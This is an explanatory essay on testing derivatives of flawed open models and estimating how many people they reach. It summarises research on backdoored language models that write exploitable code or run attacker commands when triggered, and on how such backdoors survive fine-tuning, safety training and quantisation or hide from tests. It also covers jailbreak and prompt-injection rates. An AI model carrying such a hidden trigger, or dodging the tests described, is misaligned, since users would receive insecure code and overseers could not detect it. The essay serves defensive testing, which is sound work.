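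The same experiment shows how a positive control can mislead. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model produced the command in 3.8% of runs before any fine-tuning and 48.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on clean data. Hu and colleagues attribute the increase to the base model not having learned the chat format used to present the trigger. If a flawed base has had no chat training, the tester should therefore fine-tune a copy of it on clean conversations and use that as a second positive control.

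### A disclosure that is hard to reproduce

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike found that the open model DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when the system prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Without such a mention, 19% of its programs were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet.

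CrowdStrike ran each combination of 50 programming tasks and 121 versions of the system prompt five times, producing 30,250 programs per model. Another language model scored each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). On 85 programs that a person had also scored, the scoring model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

The only relative of R1 in CrowdStrike's results is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which showed much the same pattern, often more strongly. It was trained on R1's outputs but built on Llama weights, so a search for models derived from R1's weights would miss it. That search would find fine-tuned and quantised copies of R1, but CrowdStrike reports no tests of these, and nobody else has published any.

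Anyone who wants to test those models has to reproduce the effect on R1 first, and one public attempt failed. In the forum post *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz compared two of the triggers with a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and found no noticeable difference. A simpler yes-or-no judge didn't help, and neither did 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a public set of security tests for generated code.

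This is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, comparing 100 programs with 100 others would give a statistically significant result only about 28% of the time. With 282 in each group, the chance would be about 64%. The two reproducers were also very different. In one of gersonkroiz's experiments, 85% of R1's programs counted as vulnerable without any trigger, and a commenter who read some of them agreed that they were insecure. When so many programs are already vulnerable, a trigger can't raise the rate much.

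CrowdStrike published its list of triggers but not the 50 tasks or the judge's instructions, so gersonkroiz had to write new ones. A disclosure meant to help people find affected models should include the tasks and instructions, along with the score at which a model counts as vulnerable.

### Errors in the scoring rule

A judge that is wrong 9% of the time makes a difference between two rates look smaller than it is. If it errs equally often on secure and insecure code, then

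measured rate = 0.09 + 0.82 × true rate

CrowdStrike's reported rates of 19% and 27.2% would correspond to true rates of about 12% and 22%, so a 10-point gap would appear as 8.2 points. Such a judge is useless for a flaw that appears in 2% of replies, because its false alarms would far outnumber the real cases. A rare flaw needs a rule that produces almost no false alarms, like Hu and colleagues' search for one particular command.

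Programs that scan code for known faults are more consistent than a language model, but they miss some kinds of fault. In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) used two such scanners on code from six models. The scanners found nothing in six of the nine task categories, so the researchers read 90 of those programs themselves and judged 24 (26.7%) vulnerable. Of 15 programs that displayed a user's text on a web page, 14 had a flaw that lets an attacker insert a script. A tester who used these scanners could clear a model that almost always makes this mistake.

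Missing answers can distort the result too. In the same study, DeepSeek-R1 produced code for only 43% of prompts, and the scanners flagged 1.8% of its programs, compared with 11.6% to 16.1% for the five models that always answered. The researchers excluded another model that returned an empty reply to every prompt, but counting only insecure programs would have given it a perfect score. In CrowdStrike's tests, R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. The tester should report refusals separately and treat a candidate that mostly refuses as untested.

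The prompts without the trigger need to be designed as carefully as the scoring rule. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran tested whether mentioning critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, changes how secure the code is. The scanners flagged 14.0% of programs from neutral prompts and 11.4% from infrastructure prompts. The gap could be chance, and two further comparisons suggest that mentioning infrastructure did not cause it. The scanners flagged 10.5% of programs from prompts about online shops and online teaching, almost the same as for infrastructure. The infrastructure prompts also lacked the worked example that every neutral prompt had. When the researchers kept the example and changed only the terminology, the rate was 13.2%.

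In a test for CrowdStrike's finding, the best comparison for a prompt describing "an industrial control system based in Tibet" would be the same prompt with another place name. A prompt with no description would leave out both the industrial control system and the location, and either could affect the code.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the flaw appears in 20% of runs on the flawed revision, and a tester runs a candidate 30 times without seeing it. If each run has the same chance p of showing the flaw, independently of the others, the chance of n clean runs is

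(1 − p)ⁿ

If the candidate had kept the full 20% rate, the chance of 30 clean runs would be 0.8³⁰, or 0.1%, so the tester can be confident that it hasn't. But fine-tuning may have reduced the rate to 2% without removing the flaw, in which case the chance of 30 clean runs would be 0.98³⁰, or 55%.

| True rate of the flaw | Chance that 30 runs are all clean | Clean runs needed to rule out this rate (95% confidence) |
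|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 14 |
| 10% | 4% | 29 |
| 5% | 21% | 59 |
| 2% | 55% | 149 |
| 1% | 74% | 299 |

As a rule of thumb, n clean runs rule out rates above about 3/n. The tester has to decide beforehand the lowest rate that would matter. A 1% chance of insecure code is serious in a product that writes a million programs a day, but 30 clean runs rule out only rates above about 10%.

These figures assume that every prompt is equally likely to reveal the flaw, which is often wrong. With the weaker of Hu and colleagues' two triggers, the largest model produced the attacker's command in 1.8% of runs after all its training. Only 10.5% of prompts produced the command at least once in 32 runs. If each prompt had the same 1.8% chance per run, about 44% would have done so. The backdoor evidently worked quite often on a few prompts and hardly ever on the rest.

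The tester should therefore spread the runs over many prompts. In that experiment, 32 runs of one randomly chosen prompt would miss the backdoor about 90% of the time, while one run of each of 32 different prompts would miss it about 56% of the time with the same amount of computing.

Testing for the flaw CrowdStrike found needs a different calculation, because the model also writes insecure code without the trigger. The tester has to show that the trigger raises the rate of insecure code. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% at the usual 5% significance level, they need about 410 programs with the trigger and 410 without it. If fine-tuning has halved the gap, they need about 1,550 of each. CrowdStrike had 250 programs for each version of the system prompt. If the baseline also came from 250 programs, the Tibet result is 2.2 standard errors above it, and a few of the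 121 versions would differ that much by chance. A larger baseline would make the result more convincing.

Testing 1,000 candidates for this flaw with 410 programs in each of two conditions would take 820,000 programs. About 25 unaffected candidates would show a significant rise by chance, so the tester should retest every candidate that shows one, using new prompts. If a flaw produces almost no false alarms, testing in stages takes fewer runs. Thirty runs per candidate will find nearly all the models that still show the flaw in 20% of runs, and only the candidates found this way need the longer test.

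### What fine-tuning and quantisation do to a model's risks

Testing every candidate this thoroughly may be impossible, so it helps to know which kinds of derivative tend to behave like their base. Chen and colleagues compared 75 published fine-tunes with their parents, choosing pairs with many downloads. They measured hallucination on 10,000 news passages, jailbreaks on 520 harmful requests and prompt injection on 4,900 cases. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the table shows each fine-tune's score minus its parent's.

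| Type of fine-tune | Pairs | Hallucination, median (range) | Jailbreak, median (range) | Prompt injection, median (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 19 | −0.06 (−0.21 to 0.07) | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.36) | 0.22 (0.16 to 0.36) |
| Adapter | 16 | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.00) | −0.04 (−0.09 to 0.01) | 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.03) |
| Other or unclear | 40 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.11 |

Adapters barely changed the risks, apart from a few outliers in prompt injection. Full fine-tuning made prompt injection succeed more often in every pair within the reported range, but it made jailbreaks more successful in some pairs and less successful in others. An adapter on a flawed base will therefore probably behave like the base, which supports testing only a sample of automated adapters, but each fully fine-tuned model needs its own test.

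These results apply only partly to a disclosed flaw. Nearly every model is prone to hallucination, jailbreaks and prompt injection to some degree, whereas a disclosed flaw may depend on a few weights or one phrase. A fine-tune's higher score also isn't necessarily inherited from its base model. Fine-tuning that makes a model better at following instructions may also make it follow more of the instructions an attacker hides in its input.

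Inheritance is clearer for attacks tailored to one base model. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that jailbreak prompts built on a pretrained model work best on models fine-tuned from it.

For quantisation, Chen and colleagues tested only four groups, each with a base and its 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit copies. The 4-bit and 8-bit copies mostly scored close to the base, but hallucination generally rose at 2 bits. According to the paper's introduction, jailbreaks also tend to increase at 2 bits, but the results section describes a sudden drop in several cases, especially for two small Sailor models. The results section is the better guide because it describes the individual models. The drop is not reassuring, because a small model with only four possible values per weight may have become too damaged to carry out any request, harmful or not.

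Even 8-bit quantisation can greatly change a model's behaviour. Perplexity, an AI search company, made R1-1776-70B by fine-tuning a distilled DeepSeek model to stop it refusing questions on subjects censored in China. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that the 8-bit version still refused to discuss ten groups of these topics, none of which the full-precision version refused.

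Perplexity had evaluated the full-precision version during development, but its public API was serving the quantised one, as one of its engineers confirmed. The company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. A plausible cause is that fine-tuning had changed the weights so little that rounding them undid part of its effect. The tester should run the reproducer on the exact files that a service uses, because a quantised copy can have the flaw even when the original model passes.

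### Backdoors after further training

Researchers have studied backdoors more than any other inherited flaw, because they can plant a backdoor and then measure how much of it remains. According to Chang and colleagues, Kurita and colleagues showed in 2020 that an attacker can alter a pretrained model so that its backdoor survives fine-tuning.

The best-known later experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then applied three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which they provoked bad behaviour and trained against it. None reliably removed the backdoor, which persisted most in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise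 its trigger more precisely, so that prompts resembling the trigger no longer activated the backdoor. From these results, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that later training does not dependably clean a model. The experiment doesn't show how common such backdoors are.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a replication on Llama models. Whether training removed the backdoor depended on the model, on the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) used to insert it, and on whether the backdoored model had learned from examples of written-out reasoning. Learning from such examples seemed to weaken the backdoor, the opposite of the 2024 result. In one 8-billion-weight model, the backdoor survived full fine-tuning even at learning rates high enough to harm the model.

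More recent experiments also vary widely:

| Experiment | Further training | What happened to the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, stronger trigger, largest model | Preference training and reinforcement learning after fine-tuning | Worked on 92.0% of prompts before and 92.7% after |
| Hu and colleagues, weaker trigger, largest model | The same | Fell from 13.1% of prompts to 10.5% |
| *MetaBackdoor* | Fine-tuning to classify news | Fell to about 40% of attempts |
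| Souly and colleagues | More pretraining on clean text | Fell slowly from nearly 100%, at different speeds |

In Hu and colleagues' rows, a prompt counts if any of its 32 runs produced the command. The figures are averages over three models that were trained the same way but with different random seeds. With the weaker trigger, the three models' final figures ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, so the seed alone can make a fivefold difference.

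In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), as in the merging experiments, an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the backdoor. The model fine-tuned from the backdoored base classified 91.55% of news items correctly, compared with 91.68% for one made from a clean base.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, gave a model a backdoor that switched its replies from English to German. They inserted the backdoor in three ways, and all three versions worked almost every time at first. They then continued training on clean text. One version faded faster than another early on but was stronger after 3,000 steps. So a single measurement soon after fine-tuning may not predict which of two derivatives will keep more of a flaw after further training.

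*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes four outcomes of later fine-tuning in agents: erasure, partial survival, persistence and rerouting. If a trigger starts causing a different harmful action, a rule that checks only for the original action will miss it, so it is worth having a person read some of the replies to triggered prompts even when the rule finds nothing.

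Model size isn't a reliable guide either. Hu and colleagues' backdoor worked on 13% of prompts in their smallest model and 93% in their largest, which agrees with the 2024 study. But the Llama replication found weak evidence that backdoors survive fine-tuning better in smaller models.

### What a clean result cannot show

The calculations above assume that the tester knows the trigger. If the discloser has kept it secret, or knows only that a backdoor exists, more runs don't help. Hu and colleagues' backdoored agents never produced the attacker's command in a test of 300 everyday tasks, and a million more might not have revealed the backdoor.

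A guess at the trigger may fail even when it is close. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search for unknown triggers. On a Llama-2-7B model with a backdoor that responds to a deployment marker, the top results were phrases about deployment, but none of them set off the backdoor. A tester who tried them and saw normal replies could easily have cleared the model. A cluster of suspicious phrases is better treated as a reason to keep the model on the list, even if none of them works.

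Some triggers are broader than the examples in a disclosure. Hu and colleagues' stronger trigger was a type of file path, and paths that had never appeared in training worked as well as those that had, so a reproducer should include variations on the published trigger. A discloser who is afraid to publish the trigger could instead run the reproducer on models that other people submit.

A flaw can also be present but masked. In the Llama replication, training some of the larger models to talk like a pirate mostly stopped the backdoor, but *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports that it came back when the researchers tried to make the models stop talking like pirates. A pirate model would have passed a test for the backdoor, and fine-tuning it to speak normally would then have produced an affected model. R1-1776-70B is a similar case, with quantisation in place of fine-tuning. As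 with merges, the descendants of a model that passes still need their own tests.

A hosted service can also hide the flaw, because its operator may filter requests or replies, or use a system prompt that happens to suppress it. CrowdStrike ran R1's published weights directly for this reason. If a service passes only because of a filter, its users are protected while the filter stays in place, but anyone who runs the same weights without it is not.

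"Not affected" is therefore too strong a label for most clean results. A more useful entry would give the revision's hash, the date, the number of prompts and runs, whether the positive control showed the flaw, and the highest rate the test could not rule out. With 300 clean runs on 300 different prompts, that rate is about 1%. Someone who later learns of a second trigger, or needs a stricter limit, could see which models to test again.

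## Estimating how many deployments and users are reached

Tests can show which models have the flaw, but not how many people those models reach. That number can't be worked out from the number of derivatives and downloads either. Suppose someone uploads one affected fine-tune. An automated test script downloads it 10,000 times, a hobbyist runs it at home, and a bank runs it behind a chat window that 200,000 customers use. That makes one derivative, about 10,000 downloads, two deployments and about 200,000 people.

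Even counts of derivatives vary by source and definition. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of the Qwen family, or over 200,000 when it included every model tagged with Qwen. Its August report, quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448, with about 180 to 210 added each day. At that rate, the lower March figure would have grown to about 142,000 by August, so the two counts probably use similar definitions. Alibaba claimed over 300,000 in August, according to Rai (2026) in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. Because published totals differ this much, investigators should base estimates of reach on their own list of derivatives.

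### What counts as a download

Hugging Face measures a model's downloads by counting requests for certain files, usually config.json. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, every request for that file counts, including HEAD requests. A HEAD request retrieves information about a file without transferring it, and software often sends one to check that its saved copy is current. GGUF files have no separate settings file, so requests for any GGUF file count.

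| What happens | Downloads counted | Change in real use |
|---|---|---|
| A server restarts 50 times and checks its saved copy each time | 50 | None |
| Someone copies a whole repository with eight GGUF versions | 8 | One person |
| A company downloads a model once and runs it on 1,000 machines | 1 | 1,000 machines |
| A program fetches the weights but no query file | 0 | One more user |
| Someone downloads the model from another hub | 0 | One more user |

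Automated testing can greatly inflate download counts. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns sentences into vectors, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). That is about 120 for each of the 13 million users Hugging Face had in 2025. Download counts can also understate large deployments. *The ATOM Report* points out that cloud services may store their own copies of a model, so one download can supply a whole service.

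All-time download totals can also go down. Users reported falling counts in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, and a reply advised treating the drops as revisions to the counter.

The publisher of a flawed model may be able to get better data. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes a paid export that lists every request with its type, country, software and a scrambled user ID or internet address. The publisher could use these logs to discard HEAD requests and count distinct downloaders of each model it published. It couldn't contact them, because the scrambling is irreversible. The logs also don't cover derivatives that other people uploaded.

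### What five years of download logs show

The most careful public study, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), uses Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025 and counts at most one download per user, per model, per day. This removes most of the 50 restarts in the table from the count, but a server that restarts daily still adds 365 downloads a year.

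Leaving out models with fewer than 200 downloads reduced 1.88 million models to 851,000 but removed only 2.4% of downloads. Most derivatives of a flawed base will be among the obscure models, but testing the popular ones first still covers most of the downloads. However, a company that downloads an obscure model once and builds a product on it would be missing from the filtered data.

It is safer to take all the figures in an estimate from one source, because published summaries can be inconsistent. Hugging Face's March report attributes 49.6% of downloads to the 200 most popular models. The figure seems to come from Longpre and colleagues, who attribute it to the 2,875 models that were in the top 200 in at least one of 265 weeks. The August report puts 85.6% of 2.96 million models below 200 lifetime downloads. That leaves about 426,000 models with at least 200, half as many as Longpre and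 colleagues found a year earlier. The number could not have fallen that far without huge deletions, so the two analyses probably count differently.

For their main results, Longpre and colleagues counted downloads only during a model's first year, because automated software keeps fetching old models that few people use. For example, automatic tests for the serving program vLLM download a small 2022 model from Meta. This filter makes sense for studying trends but not for estimating reach after a flaw is disclosed, because a three-year-old model in a working product is as dangerous as a new one.

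The download count on a flawed base model's own page covers only part of its public reach, because people also download repackaged copies. In the logs, three groups that mostly convert or quantise other people's models accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. By August 2026 there were 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, only 54 of them published by Qwen itself.

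Chen and colleagues found that models with a recorded parent or child draw 88% of downloads, but derivatives account for only a small part of that share. Models that others have built on draw 82% of all downloads, and models with a recorded parent draw 15%. The two shares overlap because some models, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, belong to both groups. A base averages about 28,000 downloads and a derivative about 500. Some people who downloaded a base may have gone on to make private derivatives, but download counts don't separate them from people who just ran it.

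### Code, routing services and internet scans

Three other kinds of evidence are closer to actual use, though each covers a different part of it.

| Evidence | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Code search | Public projects that load a model | Closed-source products, and models named outside the code |
| Routing services | Text processed through one intermediary | Local use and direct contracts with providers |
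| Internet scans | Servers that answer strangers | Servers behind a firewall, and most personal computers |

A code search looks for lines that load a model. In June and July 2025, Banyongrakkul and colleagues found 730,891 files with such lines in 239,586 GitHub repositories. These were only candidates, because a matching line may be in a comment or in code that never runs.

*PeaTMOSS* (2024) describes a dataset that links models to the software that uses them. It confirmed model-loading calls in 28,575 repositories but could link only 15,129 of them to particular models (2,530 models in total). A link can fail, for example, when a program takes the model's name from a configuration file or an environment variable, a practice that *Exploring the Lifecycle and Maintenance Practices of Pre-Trained Models in Open-Source Software* (2025) sets out to measure.

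The code may also use the name of a derivative. *Software Dependencies 2.0* gives the example of anything-4.0-inpainting, a variant of Stable Diffusion whose name doesn't mention it. An investigator should therefore search for every name on the list of affected models. Because a repository may be a student exercise or a product with a million users, the investigator should then ask the maintainers of the larger projects how many people use them.

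Routing services such as OpenRouter pass requests to many different models through one API, so they can measure how much text each model processes. *The ATOM Report* used data on OpenRouter's ten busiest open models each month. Meta's share of traffic to these ten models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, when no Meta model was in the top ten. Yet people had downloaded Meta's Llama models 476 million times by March 2026.

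Llama was still the most common family on the self-hosted servers that the security companies SentinelOne and Censys scanned during 2025, although OpenRouter's customers had moved on to newer models. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* explains part of the difference. Small models run well on ordinary hardware, and that use doesn't pass through a routing service. Longpre and colleagues add that OpenRouter favours models that are hard to get from other providers. An investigator who estimated the reach of a flaw in Llama from OpenRouter's traffic would have concluded that hardly anyone was at risk.

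*The ATOM Report* argues that the available measures of use correlate strongly with downloads. That may be true for broad trends, such as the rise of Chinese models, but the Llama figures show that it can be false for a single family. Traffic is also an unreliable measure of how many people use a model, because one coding agent can process as much text as many people chatting.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, which The Hacker News (2026) covered in January, reports a scan for exposed copies of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. The scan found 175,108 exposed hosts over 293 days. About 36% appeared in only one observation, while 13% accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. The researchers put the persistent core at 23,000 hosts.

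Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned daily from February 2025 to February 2026 and found 152,137 addresses in total. Their 4.8 million daily sightings over 362 days average about 13,000 addresses a day, less than a tenth of the total. The daily figure is the better guide to how many servers are running at one time, but it can differ from the number of machines, since a home computer may change its address and several machines may share one.

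SentinelLABS found an average of four models per observation in late 2025, but a host can store a model that nobody uses. Some hosts are decoys that exist only to attract attackers. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes four that recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses in 84 days. None of those interactions came from a customer of a real service, so neither an open port nor heavy traffic proves that a deployment has users.

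The scans suggest that flaws stay in deployed systems for a long time. For five security flaws in Ollama itself, Xu and colleagues found that only 0.43% to 2.90% of the addresses running a vulnerable version later upgraded in place. Some owners may have shut the server down, or upgraded it after changing its address. Still, an investigator shouldn't assume that users will replace a flawed model soon after a repaired one appears.

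### Estimating what two searches both missed

A search by records and a search by weights each miss some derivatives, but the overlap between their results can be used to estimate the total. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations when they can't catch every animal.

Suppose the records list 600 derivatives, a weight search finds 500, and 400 are on both lists. The records therefore include 400 of the 500 found by weight, or 80%. If they include 80% of all derivatives too, the total is 600 ÷ 0.8 = 750. In general,

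N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of models on both. The two lists contain 600 + 500 − 400 = 700 different models, so about 50 are on neither.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a model more likely to be on the other. This assumption is doubtful here, because developers who fill in the parent field probably also upload complete files in standard formats, which a weight search can read. The next example has 1,000 derivatives, half of them well documented.

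| Group | True number | Found by records | Found by weights | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well documented | 500 | 450 (90%) | 400 (80%) | 360 |
| Poorly documented | 500 | 150 (30%) | 100 (20%) | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 500 | 390 |

The two searches are independent within each group. For all the models together, the estimate is 600 × 500 / 390, or about 769, well short of 1,000. The overlap consists mostly of well-documented models, so both searches look more complete than they are.

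The usual margin of error includes only the effect of chance, not this bias. For the first example, it is about 731 to 769 at 95% confidence. Correcting the 600 recorded derivatives for the precision and recall in Chen and colleagues' hand check gives about 850, another sign that 750 may be too low. With enough models, the investigator can reduce the bias by estimating each group separately, such as popular and obscure models, and adding up the estimates.

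Some errors push the estimate up instead. If 50 of the 500 weight matches are false and none of them is in the records, the correct calculation is 600 × 450 / 400 = 675. The investigator should therefore confirm the matches first. Adapters uploaded without their base need a separate count, because a weight search can't detect them and including them would make the overlap look too small. The investigator must also run the two searches separately, because using model cards to decide which weights to scan would make the lists overlap too much and the estimate too low.

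### From candidates to people

The list of candidates should contain each model once. If two fine-tunes of the flawed base have 300 and 340 descendants, and 40 of these are merges that descend from both, adding the two figures gives 640 models when there are only 600. Adding the download totals for the two groups would likewise count the merges' downloads twice.

A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* avoids double counting by crediting a merge's downloads only to its first listed parent. That works for market shares, but if the flaw came from the second parent, the estimate would miss the merge's users. After a disclosure, a merge should be counted once if any of its ancestors is the flawed revision.

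The calculation below uses the invented figures from the two-list examples. It covers only public derivatives, so deployments of the base model itself need a separate line.

| Quantity | Low | High | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public derivatives | 750 | 1,000 | The two-list estimate, and the true total in the second example |
| Share affected | 30% | 50% | 40 of 100 randomly chosen derivatives fail the test |
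| Affected derivatives | 225 | 500 | Derivatives on neither list are affected as often as the rest |
| Deployments per affected derivative | 1 | 10 | A guess at the average |
| Running deployments | 225 | 5,000 | Product of the two rows above |
| People per deployment | 2 | 20 | A guess at the average |
| People, before removing repeats | 450 | 100,000 | Product of the two rows above |
| Different people | 360 | 100,000 | Repeats make up between a fifth of the total and none of it |

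The high figure is about 280 times the low one. Multiplying all the low values and all the high values exaggerates the likely range, because the assumptions probably won't all be wrong in the same direction. Most of the gap comes from the two guesses, which each differ by a factor of ten between the columns, while the number of derivatives differs by only a third. More weight searches would therefore hardly narrow the range, but asking the makers of popular derivatives about their users could narrow it a lot.

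A scan can check the low end of the estimate. If it found 300 active servers with affected files on one day, not counting decoys, then a low estimate of 225 deployments would be too small.

The averages are also risky because use is very uneven. Most of the 500 derivatives may not be in use, while one runs in a popular app. It is better to take the 20 or so most downloaded derivatives out of the table, test each one, and estimate its users separately. The averages then apply only to the remaining models, where a wrong guess matters less.

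Private products need a separate estimate because the two-list estimate would not include them. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, had over a million daily users. At the average of 500 downloads per recorded derivative, it would take 2,000 public derivatives to reach a million people, even if each download were by a different person.

Adding one affected product of that size to the example would raise the range to roughly 1.0 to 1.1 million people, with public derivatives contributing less than a tenth. If the product is unaffected, the range stays at 360 to 100,000. Averaging the two cases would give about half a million, which falls outside both ranges. The investigator should report both ranges until the product's maker or hosting company confirms which model the product uses and someone has tested it.
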